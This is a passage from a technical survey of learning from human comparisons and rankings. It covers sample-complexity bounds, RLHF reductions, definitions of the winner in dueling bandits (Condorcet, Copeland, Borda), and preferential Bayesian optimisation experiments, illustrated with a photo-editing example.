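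With constants this close to 1, the choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and the team's crowd workers generally made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring. In the fuller paper, Shah and colleagues prove that the choice depends only on σ, σ_c and B, not on the number of options or answers, but they leave the exact boundary to future work. They also extend the analysis to questions that ask for the best of m options, with m small and the sets fixed in advance. There, m changes only the constant factor, as it does in adaptive searches.

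Which pairs the system compares can matter more than the kind of answer. Suppose it arranges the photographs in a list and compares each one only with the next. To relate the first photograph to the last, it has to add up 1,088 estimated differences, along with their errors. The worst-case total squared error is then at least of order n³/T. If the system spreads its comparisons over all pairs, or compares every photograph with a single reference, the error is of order n²/T. For 1,089 photographs, these orders differ by a factor of about a thousand.

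### When the options are related

All these bounds contain the number of options, because the system has to learn about each one separately. A Gaussian process lets it learn about many at once. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, derived bounds for searches that use this kind of structure, with answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The bounds are on regret, the total over all questions of how far the options shown fall short of the best one. After T questions, the regret is at most of order √(Γ(T) × T), up to logarithmic factors. Γ(T) is the most information about the objective that the system could gain from T questions. It depends on the kernel, the rule for how similarity decreases with distance.

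The best known bound for a search that uses noisy utilities instead of comparisons is of the same order. For the kernel in the photograph example, Γ(T) grows like a power of log T, so the number of answers grows as 1/ε² apart from logarithmic factors. The number of options appears only inside a logarithm. For the rougher Matérn family of kernels, the number of answers grows as (1/ε)^(2 + D/ν), where D is the number of settings and ν measures smoothness. With six settings and ν = 2.5, halving ε takes about 21 times as many answers, whether the person gives scores or comparisons.

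The difficulty was that comparisons between very unequal options reveal almost nothing about how unequal they are. Kayal and colleagues measure this with κ (unrelated to the κ in Theorem 1), the reciprocal of the logistic curve's slope at its flattest relevant point. It is 4 at a tie and above 22,028 if utilities range from −5 to 5. An earlier bound by Pásztor and colleagues contained κ², which is nearly 500 million for that range.

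Kayal and colleagues' program avoids this factor by working in rounds. Within a round, it repeatedly asks about the pair whose difference is most uncertain, and waits until the end of the round to use the answers. It then removes every option that is, with high confidence, worse than another. The remaining options are closer in utility, so later comparisons fall on the steep part of the curve. With 10,000 questions there are at most five rounds, and the first has 100 questions.

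This is the strongest theoretical case for comparisons, but the bound applies only once T exceeds a threshold, and the large κ still enters the calculation for the first round. A photographer who answers 30 questions may have answered too few for the theorem to apply. The match with scores is also partly informal, because the lower bound for scores assumes Gaussian noise, while the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise. Kayal and colleagues acknowledge this and present the match as a justification, not as a proof that their bound is the best possible.

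### Turning comparisons into rewards

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning by building a layer between the person and an ordinary learning algorithm. The algorithm queries the layer for the reward of each attempt at the task, as though a reward function existed. The layer keeps the set of reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. If these functions give nearly the same difference in reward between the attempt and a fixed reference attempt, the layer returns that difference without consulting the person. Otherwise, the person compares the two attempts m times, and the layer converts the share of wins into a difference in reward.

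Under the Bradley-Terry model, an attempt that wins 73% of its comparisons with another is about 1 unit better. With 100 comparisons, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.23. The standard error rises to about 0.75 if the attempt is 4 units better, because the logistic curve is flatter there.

The theorem keeps the two costs apart. The algorithm needs no more practice attempts than it would with real rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in them. The number of human answers is at most of order

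d²/(α² g²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, α is the smallest slope of the curve that links reward differences to choices, and g is the error that the algorithm tolerates. Even if the algorithm makes millions of attempts, the layer asks for answers only while it is still learning the reward function.

This guarantee can be very weak when the slope α is small. If the total rewards of two attempts can differ by up to 2, 1/α² is about 91, and if they can differ by up to 10, it is about 485 million. The system also has to know the curve, and the curve cannot be a sudden step, because error-free comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. Wang and colleagues have shown that existing algorithms can learn from comparisons without extra practice, which is a much weaker result than showing that one comparison is as informative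 as one reward.

### Guarantees that improve with longer rankings

The number of comparisons needed may be of the same order as the number of scores, but rankings should still beat comparisons, and for some years theorems did not establish this. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) lists three earlier guarantees for rankings of K options. The error bound grows as K² in one and as K³ in the other two. Read literally, these bounds would mean that longer rankings make learning harder.

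Ranking more answers cannot make the learning problem itself harder. A program that receives a ranking of ten answers can keep the order of two and ignore the other eight, which under the Plackett-Luce model leaves an ordinary Bradley-Terry comparison. The growth with K therefore comes from how the earlier proofs bounded the error.

Lee and colleagues remove it with a tighter bound on the error of the estimated weights and a new rule for choosing what to rank. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In each round, the program receives a prompt and starts with the pair of answers about which it is most uncertain. It adds further answers one at a time as long as the average uncertainty per answer does not fall, up to a maximum of K. The person ranks the whole set. When every set has K answers, the expected shortfall of the final policy is of order

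d/√(KT),

apart from logarithmic factors and a second term that shrinks faster as T grows. Reaching a given quality therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/K, and moving from pairs to rankings of ten saves a factor of five. Their lower bound, of order d/(K√T), leaves room for a factor of 25.

The second term is a serious limitation. In the better of the two versions, it is of order d²e^(6B)/T, where B limits the size of the weights. With B = 1, five features and rankings of five answers, it becomes smaller than the first term only after about 20 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations, the benefit appeared much sooner. With five features and 100 possible answers per prompt, the shortfall after 200 rounds decreased as K rose from 2 to 10. It also decreased with K on two sets of real questions and answers, although a reward model rather than people supplied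 the rankings.

The better version splits each ranking into pairs and treats them as independent comparisons, even though they overlap. Developers of language models have done the same. Splitting avoids a computationally heavy calculation, and in the simulations with five features it left a smaller shortfall than fitting the full ranking model. The benefit of ranking therefore does not depend on a special way of fitting the answers.

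### Noise, structure and constants

These savings depend on how large the gaps between options are compared with the noise, not on the ratio of the bit ceilings. Picking the best of 33 has a ceiling of 5.0 bits against 1 for a pair, yet it saves a factor of 32 without errors and less than 2 among near-ties. The saving can exceed 5 because most of the capacity of pairwise answers goes to details about the losers, which a 33-way question doesn't collect. It can fall below 5 because the choice among near-tied options is mostly chance, so the answer carries far less information than its ceiling. Near-ties become more common as a search succeeds, because the gaps between options shrink.

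Structure in the problem can reduce the number of questions more than a richer answer does. If options are unrelated, the bounds grow in proportion to their number, so a question that covers 33 of them is attractive. If utility varies smoothly or depends on a few features, a comparison also gives the system information about options that were not shown. Smoothness helps with a slider too, because neighbouring positions are then nearly tied and choosing either does little harm. But no theorem in this section gives the number of slider answers a search needs, and Kayal and colleagues class Mikkola and colleagues' method as a heuristic without formal guarantees.

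The number of slider answers needed can depend heavily on the goal and the assumed structure. Suppose utility along the brightness line falls by a quarter of the squared distance from the best position, and slider answers follow the Plackett-Luce model. The person then lands on the exact best position 28% of the time and within one position of it 72% of the time. For a photographer who would accept a neighbouring position, one answer is usually enough. Finding the exact position 99% of the time would require averaging about 50 answers.

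If the program knows that the curve is symmetric, it can find the peak's exact position with far fewer comparisons. It asks the person to compare two distant positions, such as 1 and 30, and the answer shows which side of 15.5 the peak is on. Even if the peak is at 15 or 16, their utilities differ by about 7 units, so the person will almost never choose wrongly. Six such comparisons are enough to locate a peak near the middle of the line. But if utility falls faster on one side than the other, the same comparisons can lead to the wrong position, however many times the person answers them.

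## What counts as the winner of many duels

Most of the theorems above assume that every option has a utility, so the best option is the one with the highest utility. But a program that runs duels never observes utilities. With enough duels, it can learn the probability p(x, y) that option x beats option y for each pair, where p(y, x) = 1 − p(x, y). It then needs a rule for picking one option from these probabilities, and different rules can pick different options.

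### Condorcet, Copeland and Borda

A Condorcet winner beats every other option with probability above one half:

p(x, y) > 1/2 for every y other than x.

There can be only one, because two such options would have to beat each other, and there may be none.

The Copeland score of an option is the share of the others that it beats. With n options,

S(x) = (number of options y ≠ x with p(x, y) > 1/2) / (n − 1).

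This score ignores the margin of each win, as *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) points out. The soft-Copeland score includes it, by averaging the probabilities themselves:

C(x) = (sum of p(x, y) over all y ≠ x) / (n − 1).

If brightness and contrast can take any value instead of 33 positions each, integrals over the space of options X replace the sums:

S(x) = (1 / Vol(X)) × ∫ 1[p(x, y) ≥ 1/2] dy

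C(x) = (1 / Vol(X)) × ∫ p(x, y) dy

Here Vol(X) is the volume of the space, and 1[…] equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. On a finite set, some option always has the highest score, though several may tie. A Condorcet winner has a Copeland score of 1, which no other option can match, so it is also the only Copeland winner.

González and colleagues use "Condorcet winner" in an unusual sense, for the option with the highest soft-Copeland score. That score is an option's chance of beating a random opponent, and it was in use before it had this name. In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) call it the Borda score, after a voting rule. *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits* (2019) uses the same quantity on continuous sets and calls it the Borda function.

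### When the winners coincide

The difference in names doesn't matter if one utility function u and one increasing link function ν generate all the answers, so that p(x, y) = ν(u(x) − u(y)) with ν(0) = 1/2. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both have this form. If option a has higher utility than every other option y, then u(a) − u(y) is always positive, so p(a, y) is always above 1/2 and a is the Condorcet winner.

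Comparing a with any other option x shows that a also has the highest soft-Copeland score. Against a third option y, the difference u(a) − u(y) is larger than u(x) − u(y), so a is more likely to win than x is. *Factored Bandits* (2018) uses the same inequality in its analysis of duels. In duels between a and x, a wins more than half the time and x less than half. Every term in a's average is therefore higher than the matching term in x's. The same reasoning applies to any two options with different utilities, so the score ranks all of them correctly.

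González and colleagues argue more briefly that the score is highest at a point that beats all the others, and that only the optimum does. A point that beats all the others doesn't always have the highest average, so the argument needs the shared utility function. Their program also fits its Gaussian process to pairs of options instead of to utilities, so its estimates may not match any single utility function, even if the person has one.

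### A winner that barely wins

Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.99.

| Option | Chance against A | Chance against B | Chance against C | Copeland score | Soft-Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | 0 | 0.25 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher average win rate. No utility function with a single link fits these numbers, because A does equally well against B and C, which would require B and C to have equal utility, yet B almost always beats C.

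A group of people can produce such a table. Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 rank the photographs A, B, C, one ranks them A, C, B, and 49 rank them B, C, A. If a randomly chosen member of the group judges each duel, the probabilities are those above. A is the favourite of 51 people and the last choice of 49, while 99 people put B first or second.

Jamieson and colleagues think B should win in cases like this, and give the example of choosing a T-shirt design by asking many users. They add that the Borda winner is less sensitive to errors in the estimates. If A's chance of beating B were 0.49 instead of 0.51, A would no longer be the Condorcet winner, but its average would fall by only 0.01. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) instead see good reason to insist on the Condorcet winner when it exists, because people prefer it to each alternative.

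Another weakness of the Borda winner is that it depends on the bad options. Without C, A's average is 0.51 and B's is 0.49, so B leads only because the set includes a photograph that nobody ranks first. The range of the brightness slider could affect the result in the same way, because it determines how many nearly black photographs enter the average.

The table could also come from one person whose errors depend on the pair. B and C might differ only in brightness, which makes the better one obvious, while A differs from both in so many ways that the person can hardly choose. If the person slightly prefers A, A is the best photograph and the soft-Copeland score picks the wrong one. For one person with a stable preference order, the Condorcet winner is the safer definition, because it only requires that the person choose the better option in each pair more than half the time.

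The two winners can also differ without such extreme probabilities. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of matching candidates to positions in which the matching that beats every other averages 0.615, while a different one averages 0.64.

### Cycles

Suppose three people rank the photographs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. There is no Condorcet winner, although each person is consistent, and all three photographs have Copeland and soft-Copeland scores of 0.5. With unequal margins, the soft-Copeland score can break the tie. If A beats B with probability 0.9 and the other two probabilities are 0.6, the Copeland scores are still equal, but the soft-Copeland scores are 0.65 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.35 for B.

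Zoghi and colleagues looked for such cases in web search. They took 136 methods of ranking web pages, each based on a single feature such as PageRank, and compared every pair 400,000 times using simulated users whose clicks depended on experts' relevance ratings. They then drew random subsets of the methods and found that the chance of a subset having a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew.

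The Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51% of the preference matrices, while the Copeland and von Neumann winners overlapped in 99.9%. The von Neumann winner is a lottery over options that maximises the chance of beating its toughest opponent. It always exists, and it puts all its weight on the Condorcet winner when there is one.

The 51% figure may have little relevance to a person editing a photograph, because the data combined many search queries and the simulated users were browsing to learn about several sides of a topic. With two other models of clicking, the full set of 136 methods did have a Condorcet winner. The preferences that form a cycle can also be very weak. In one set of five methods, the first beats the third with probability 0.519, the third beats the second with 0.519, and the second beats the first with 0.516. Users would lose very little with any of these three.

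*Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2016) includes a table of preferences among 16 types of sushi, drawn from a survey of 5,000 Japanese people. In this table, mildly fatty tuna is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. It beats each of the other 15 types, though it beats fatty tuna with a probability of only 0.512. It also has the highest average probability of winning, 0.739 against 0.734 for fatty tuna.

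### Pooled answers and average utility

Developers who train a reward model on many people's answers choose among these definitions, whether or not they intend to. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that RLHF picks the Borda winner if nothing limits how far training can move the system from its starting point. This happens because a single Bradley-Terry model has to reproduce each option's overall share of wins, so an option that wins a larger share gets a higher reward.

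A high share of wins doesn't guarantee a high average utility. In the example with 100 people, A would be the better choice if its 51 supporters loved it and everyone else was nearly indifferent. Gölz and colleagues measure how much utility can be lost when people's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which a higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, a person picks an option with utility 1 over an option with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. At this β, if each person answers one comparison, no rule can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average utility. The von Neumann winner reaches this limit, while for large β the Borda winner can guarantee at most about half as much. These are worst cases, so Borda may do well on ordinary data.

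### Why the soft-Copeland score is flat near the top

Even when a single utility function generates all the answers, the soft-Copeland score separates good options poorly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability p(x, y) rises with u(x) at a rate of p(x, y) × (1 − p(x, y)). The score is an average of these probabilities, so its slope is the average of their slopes:

dC/du(x) = average of p(x, y) × (1 − p(x, y)) over opponents y.

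Each term is largest, at 0.25, when the opponents are equal, and is close to zero when one is far better. The table shows the effect of raising an option's utility by 0.5.

| Opponent's utility below the option's, at first | Chance of winning before | Chance after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99997 | 0.00002 |

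Near the optimum, most opponents are much worse, so they contribute almost nothing to the slope. Suppose 5% of the versions are about as good as a given photograph and the other 95% are 10 units worse. Improving the photograph by 0.5 raises its score from 0.975 to 0.981. To detect the improvement at two standard errors, a program would need about 4,600 duels against random opponents for each of the original and the improved photograph, but only about 63 duels if it compared the two directly.

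The score's peak is also shallower than the utility's. At the best brightness, the utility's slope is zero, so the score's curvature equals the utility's curvature multiplied by the average of p(1 − p). In this example that average is about 0.0125, so the score's curvature is about 1/80 of the utility's.

*Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits* uses the score because one duel against a random opponent gives an unbiased estimate of it. Its guarantee requires the link function to have a minimum slope, and the logistic function's minimum slope is tiny when utilities range widely, as in Kayal and colleagues' bounds. The flattening may also make the function easier to fit. In experiments, *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023) found that the Borda function almost always had a smaller norm than the reward function. The norm measures how large and uneven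 a function is, and functions with a small norm are generally easier to fit.

One remedy is to choose the opponents more carefully. In two sets of web-search data, Jamieson and colleagues found that comparisons with a few opponents were enough to show that the top option was better than a given rival. Their program tests the remaining candidates against the same random opponents, and drops a candidate once comparisons with the few most informative opponents show it is behind. With a single utility function, a program could go further and average only over strong opponents, since the proof above works for any common set of opponents.

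### What a program has to establish

Finding the Borda winner is an ordinary problem of estimating averages, because each duel with a random opponent is a win with probability C(x). To name the winner with an error probability of at most δ, a program needs on the order of

ln(1/δ) × the sum of 1/(gap in score)² over all rivals

duels, up to logarithmic factors. Jamieson and colleagues proved that no program can do better without knowing more about the table of probabilities. In the example with A, B and C, the gaps are 0.23 and 0.49, and the sum is about 23.

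A program can certify a Condorcet winner in two ways, and *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) combines them in one algorithm. The program can check that the winner beats every rival. This takes on the order of ln(1/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ² duels, where Δ is the amount by which the winner's chance of beating a given rival exceeds one half. In the example both margins are 0.01, so the sum is 20,000. Or, if the program knows that a Condorcet winner exists, it can show that every other option loses to something. C clearly loses to B, but B loses only to A, and by only 0.01, so the sum is still about 10,000. In this example, certifying the Condorcet winner is therefore hundreds of times harder than certifying the Borda winner.

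Elimination saves more duels when the winner is nearly tied with options that lose badly to others, but the program must first find the opponents that beat those options. If only s of n options beat a given option by a margin of at least Δ, finding one takes on the order of n/(sΔ²) duels, and confirming the result takes ln(1/δ)/Δ² more. Saad and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid either set of duels, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations with up to 900 options, the number of duels grew more slowly with their algorithm than with two earlier ones. With a single utility function, elimination doesn't save duels this way, because the best option is also every rival's strongest opponent.

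These bounds also weaken one argument for the Borda winner. Jamieson and colleagues objected that the best known guarantees for finding a Condorcet winner grew at least with the square of the number of options. The sum for the direct check has one term per rival, so it grows in proportion to the number of options when the margins are fixed.

Finding a Copeland winner can take far more duels than checking a Condorcet winner, because a program has to put an upper limit on how many opponents beat its choice and show that every rival loses to at least as many. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023) proves a worst-case lower bound of order (n²/Δ²) ln(1/δ), where every margin is at least Δ. The worst cases occur when even the best option beats only about half the others. For 1,089 photographs and margins of 0.1, n²/Δ² is about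 119 million, compared with about 109,000 for the direct check of a Condorcet winner. If preferences are transitive, the growth falls to roughly n log n. The paper also allows people to answer that they have no preference, and gives an option half a point for each opponent against which this is the most likely answer.

### Searching for a Condorcet winner that does not exist

Elimination is risky because it depends on a Condorcet winner existing. Komiyama and colleagues illustrate this with four options. Options 2, 3 and 4 form a cycle, in which 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each with probability 0.9. Option 1 beats each of them with probability 0.6. A program that assumes a Condorcet winner exists can rule out 2, 3 and 4 using only the duels among them, and then name option 1.

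Now suppose option 1 loses to each of the others with probability 0.6. The duels among 2, 3 and 4 are unchanged, so a program that relied only on them would still pick option 1, which is now the worst of the four by either score. To avoid this mistake, the program has to test option 1 directly. But a program that stops only when it finds an option that beats all the others would never finish, because there isn't one.

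In experiments on search data, algorithms that assume a Condorcet winner performed badly when there was none. Zoghi and colleagues tested one such algorithm, RUCB, on a problem with five ranking methods and no Condorcet winner, and found that its regret grew at a constant rate because it kept choosing inferior methods. Komiyama and colleagues found that another, RMED1, had the lowest regret on a web-search problem with a Condorcet winner, but a large regret on problems without one. Their own Copeland algorithm did well in both situations.

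## Simulated searches with duels

In a simulated search, a known mathematical function replaces the person. A computer calculates the result of each duel from the function's values, usually with some random errors, and the program receives only the winner. Because the researchers know the function, they can check how good the program's recommendation is, which they could not do with a photographer.

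### A classifier over pairs

González and colleagues' program learns to predict the winner of any duel. It joins the coordinates of the two options into a single input, so the duel between (10, 20) and (16, 12) becomes the point (10, 20, 16, 12). A Gaussian process gives every point a hidden value, and the logistic function turns that value into the probability that the first option wins. Duels with similar inputs get similar probabilities, so the program can use 200 results to predict the other half a million.

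To get from predictions to a recommendation, the program estimates each option's soft-Copeland score, its average chance of beating a random opponent. The score is an integral that usually has no exact formula, so the program uses Monte Carlo integration. It draws M opponents x₁, …, x_M uniformly from the space and averages the predictions:

C(x) ≈ (1/M) × (sum of the predicted p(x, x_k) over the M opponents).

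On a grid it can average over every point instead. The option with the highest estimate is the program's current answer.

Joining the coordinates doubles the dimension of the problem, which González and colleagues name as a limitation. A 6-dimensional objective, for example, becomes 12-dimensional. If each setting has room for about 8 separate neighbourhoods, as in the earlier example, two settings give 64 neighbourhoods of options but 4,096 of pairs. Six settings give 262,144 neighbourhoods of options and about 69 billion of pairs.

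The alternative is to put the Gaussian process on utility and derive each duel from a difference in utility. Fauvel and Chalk (2021), in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization*, write out what this implies for pairs. If k is the covariance between the utilities of two options, the covariance between the hidden values of the duels (x, y) and (x′, y′) is

k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(y, x′).

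Suppose A has beaten B, and A, B and C all lie 12 grid steps apart. Under this formula, the duels A–B and A–C have a correlation of 0.5, because A takes part in both. If the program instead applies the usual similarity rule to the joined coordinates, the correlation is 0.01, because B and C are far apart, and the program learns almost nothing about A's chances against C from A's win over B. One advantage of the pair model is that it can represent cycles.

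### Three rules for the next duel

González and colleagues tested three rules for choosing duels. One of them, pure exploration, picks the duel whose win probability is most uncertain. It does not use the variance of the answer, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first option wins.

Take two duels that the program rates at fifty-fifty. The person has compared the first pair 50 times, so the program knows that the win probability is 0.5, give or take 0.07. It has never asked about the second pair, and thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Both answers have a variance of 0.25, but that variance has two parts:

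variance of the answer = variance of the win probability + average of p(1 − p).

For the first pair the parts are 0.005 and 0.245, and for the second they are 0.16 and 0.09. More answers can remove only the first part, the variance of the win probability, because the other part is randomness in the person's choices. A 51st answer about the first pair is nearly pure noise, while a single answer about the second would make the program 90% sure which option is better. Fauvel and Chalk call the variance of the win probability epistemic uncertainty, and find that it behaves much like information gain. They also give an exact formula for it when answers follow a normal curve, whereas González and colleagues had used random sampling.

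Even with the right kind of uncertainty, pure exploration spends duels on pairs of bad options. Copeland expected improvement looks instead for duels that could raise the highest score, c*. For a possible duel between x and y, the program imagines each result in turn, refits the model and finds the new highest score. The duel is worth

p(x, y) × max(0, c*(if x wins) − c*) + p(y, x) × max(0, c*(if y wins) − c*).

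Suppose x has a 30% chance of winning a duel. If a win would raise the highest score from 0.80 to 0.84 and a loss would leave it unchanged, the duel is worth 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.012. Each candidate duel needs two refits, one for each outcome, so a line of 33 points requires 1,056 refits before every question, and the photograph's grid requires nearly 1.2 million.

Dueling Thompson sampling takes less computation because it picks the two options one after the other. The program draws one complete set of win probabilities at random from its model, computes soft-Copeland scores from that draw, and picks the top scorer as the first option. It then picks the opponent against which the first option's win probability is most uncertain. If (16, 12) has a 60% chance of being the top scorer and (20, 9) has a 30% chance, they are the first pick in about 60% and 30% of duels. As answers accumulate, the draws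 vary less and the program concentrates on fewer options.

### Two hundred duels on small problems

The team tested these rules on the one-dimensional Forrester function and three two-dimensional functions (six-hump camel, Goldstein and Levy), with 33 grid points per dimension. Each run started with 5 random duels and had a budget of 200 more. The team ran most methods 20 times on each function, from the same starting duels.

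Dueling Thompson sampling consistently performed best. Pure exploration gave reasonable answers but did worse in two dimensions, where it had more space to cover. Copeland expected improvement returned too often to options that already looked good. It was so slow that the team ran it only five times, and only on the Forrester function. Random duels settled on worse answers, but the random method also recommended whichever option had won most often instead of using the model, so we can't tell how much the choice of duels mattered.

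An earlier method by Eric Brochu, which models utility directly and picks duels by expected improvement, also did poorly. This is not clear evidence for modelling pairs, because the method's rule for picking duels may be the cause. Fauvel and Chalk later compared nine such rules, all using the same utility model, on 34 functions, with 80 duels per run and 40 runs per function. Brochu's expected-improvement rule came eighth, just ahead of random duels, probably because it often matched an option against itself.

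In that benchmark, a rule earned a point for every rival it outranked on each function. Two rules tied for first with 141 points each, and both put the current favourite into every duel. One chose the challenger whose result was most uncertain, and the other chose the one with the highest optimistic estimate of utility. A version of dueling Thompson sampling adapted to the utility model came fourth with 106 points, and random duels scored 21. The order varied a lot between functions, so a ranking based on four of them could easily change with a different set.

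Modelling similarity between options made a larger difference than the choice among the better rules. González and colleagues also ran Sparring, a bandit method in which two independent players each choose one side of the duel. Each player learns about every option separately, inferring nothing from its neighbours. On the six-hump camel function, with about a thousand grid points, Sparring had to try every point before it could improve. It had only nearly converged after 4,000 duels, whereas Dueling Thompson sampling reached its answer in 200.

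### Why 2,000 random duels missed

Mikkola and colleagues used the same kind of pair model to illustrate their claim that comparisons carry little information. They fitted it to 2,000 random duels on the six-hump camel function, whose lowest value is −1.032. To find the minimum, they searched for the point with the highest soft-Copeland score, averaged over 33 × 33 opponents. This took 41 minutes on a desktop-class processor and returned a point with a value of 0.105, at a distance of 0.67 from the minimum. A search with random slider questions did as well after its first few answers.

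The limit of one bit per comparison cannot explain this result by itself. Identifying one point on a 33 × 33 grid takes 10.1 bits, and 2,000 comparisons can provide at most 2,000 bits. Noise and predictable results lower that total, but an average of only 0.005 bit per answer would have been enough to locate the best point.

The answer was also very poor for so many duels. On the function's usual domain, from −3 to 3 in one coordinate and −2 to 2 in the other, about 8% of points have a value of 0.105 or lower. Drawing a dozen points at random and keeping the best would do about as well on average, and would take 11 error-free duels.

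Choosing the duels at random is probably the main cause. Of 2,000 random duels, only about 12 would match two points from the best 8%, and most of the rest would compare points that nobody would recommend. *Duel-Evolve* (2026), which uses duels to search among a language model's outputs, also advises against comparing options that are almost certainly not the best. On the same function, and with the same kind of model and score, González and colleagues needed only 200 duels when the program chose the duels. Random duels also came last in Fauvel and Chalk's benchmark, where every rule had a utility model.

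The pair model makes poor use of the answers from random duels. With 4,096 neighbourhoods of pairs, 2,000 random duels would leave about 60% of them empty. A utility model would have only 64 neighbourhoods to learn about, and each would appear in the duels about 60 times.

The soft-Copeland score is flat, so small errors in the model can then lead the search to return the wrong point. If answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true minimum beats the returned point in 76% of direct duels, and about 11 such duels would be enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. But the minimum's soft-Copeland score is only about 0.06 higher, because both points beat most of the domain. Even without errors in the answers, the gap is only 0.08. If the model's average predictions are off by that much, the wrong point scores highest.

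The location of the returned point suggests that the model may have smoothed too heavily. The function has two equally good minima, at (0.090, −0.713) and (−0.090, 0.713). The program returned (0.177, −0.049), which lies between them, 0.18 from the midpoint. The function rises to 0 at the midpoint, a low ridge compared with the corners of the domain, where it reaches 163. A model that smoothed too heavily would miss the ridge and merge the two good regions into one, with its best point near the middle. A few duels between the middle and either minimum would have corrected this, but choosing duels at random rarely produces them.

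Mikkola and colleagues describe a single test and did not repeat it with a utility model, so it is uncertain how much the pair model and the flat score contributed. In their main experiment, which used 100 questions per run on functions of 2 to 20 dimensions, random duels and a variant of dueling Thompson sampling both did worse than every slider strategy. But the experiment changed the model along with the type of question. The slider program modelled utility directly, while the duel program had to learn a function of up to 40 dimensions.

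### Modelling utility directly

Most later searches model utility and recommend the option with the highest estimate, which avoids both the doubled dimension and the flat score. *DT-PBO* (2025), which replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree, distinguishes preferential Bayesian optimisation from duelling bandits because it models the hidden utility, while duelling bandits keep only pairwise probabilities.

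In *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization*, Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt (2018) built an early version for engineering problems such as making a driverless car's ride comfortable. Users could also call two options equivalent. In simulations, the program picked the new option with the highest expected improvement and compared it with the current favourite. This beat random choice and pure exploration, whether the simulated user noticed differences as small as 0.001 or only those above 0.1. Both alternatives were weak, so the result does not conflict with the low rank of expected improvement in Fauvel and Chalk's benchmark.

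Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, derived a rule from the question of which duel would be best if it were the last one. For each pair, the program computes the expected utility of the better option,

E[max(u(x), u(y))],

and asks about the pair with the highest value. They prove that, if the person makes no errors, this pair is an optimal last question. If answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the recommendation after the duel has an expected utility at most 0.28 units below what the best error-free question would give.

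Astudillo and colleagues tested the rule on six problems of 4 to 7 dimensions. Each run used 4d random questions, where d is the number of dimensions, and 150 chosen ones. Three objectives were standard test functions, and the others came from a car-cabin design problem, people's sushi preferences, and 100 real comparisons of computer-generated fire. The answers during the search were simulated for all six problems. The new rule did best on five of them and took 7 to 12 seconds to choose each question. The team left the rules of González and colleagues out of the comparison because the integral in the soft-Copeland score makes them impractical even at moderate dimensions.

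Rules borrowed from ordinary Bayesian optimisation can fail with duels. One such rule stops showing the current favourite once its utility is well known. This makes sense when the program can measure utilities directly, since measuring the same option again reveals little. In duels, however, the program judges new options by comparing them with the favourite. Without it, the program learns which challengers beat each other but not whether any beats the favourite. Astudillo and colleagues prove that, on some problems, this rule never closes the gap to the best option, however many duels it runs.

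Asking for the best of four options instead of two reduced the number of questions needed to reach a given quality. Going from four to six helped less, and less consistently. An earlier study by Siivola and colleagues found only a marginal benefit from larger sets. Both results are consistent with the theorems on winner feedback, since larger sets help when one option stands out but add little when the options are nearly tied.

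With noisy answers, the rule of Astudillo and colleagues only approximates the best last question. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for the noisy case. The knowledge gradient is the expected rise, from one answer, in the highest estimated utility. It resembles Copeland expected improvement, but the program doesn't have to refit its model for each imagined result. If x beats y, the estimate for any option z rises by

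(φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) × Cov(u(z), u(x) − u(y)) / √(Var(u(x) − u(y)) + 1).

Here τ is the expected difference between x and y divided by the same square root, and φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution functions. If x and y start with equal estimates and independent uncertainties of variance 1, a win for x raises its estimate by 0.46 and lowers y's by the same amount. The estimates for options similar to x also rise, but by less. The formula is exact only under the program's Gaussian model of utility, which is itself an approximation.

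Wu and Gardner tested the rule on six functions with d = 2 to 7 dimensions, using 4d + 100 duels and 20 runs. They set the noise so that duels among the best 1% of options gave the wrong answer either 10% or 30% of the time. At the lower noise level, the knowledge gradient beat random duels, the rule of Astudillo and colleagues and a standard expected-improvement rule on every function but one. At the higher level, it beat nearly all of them.

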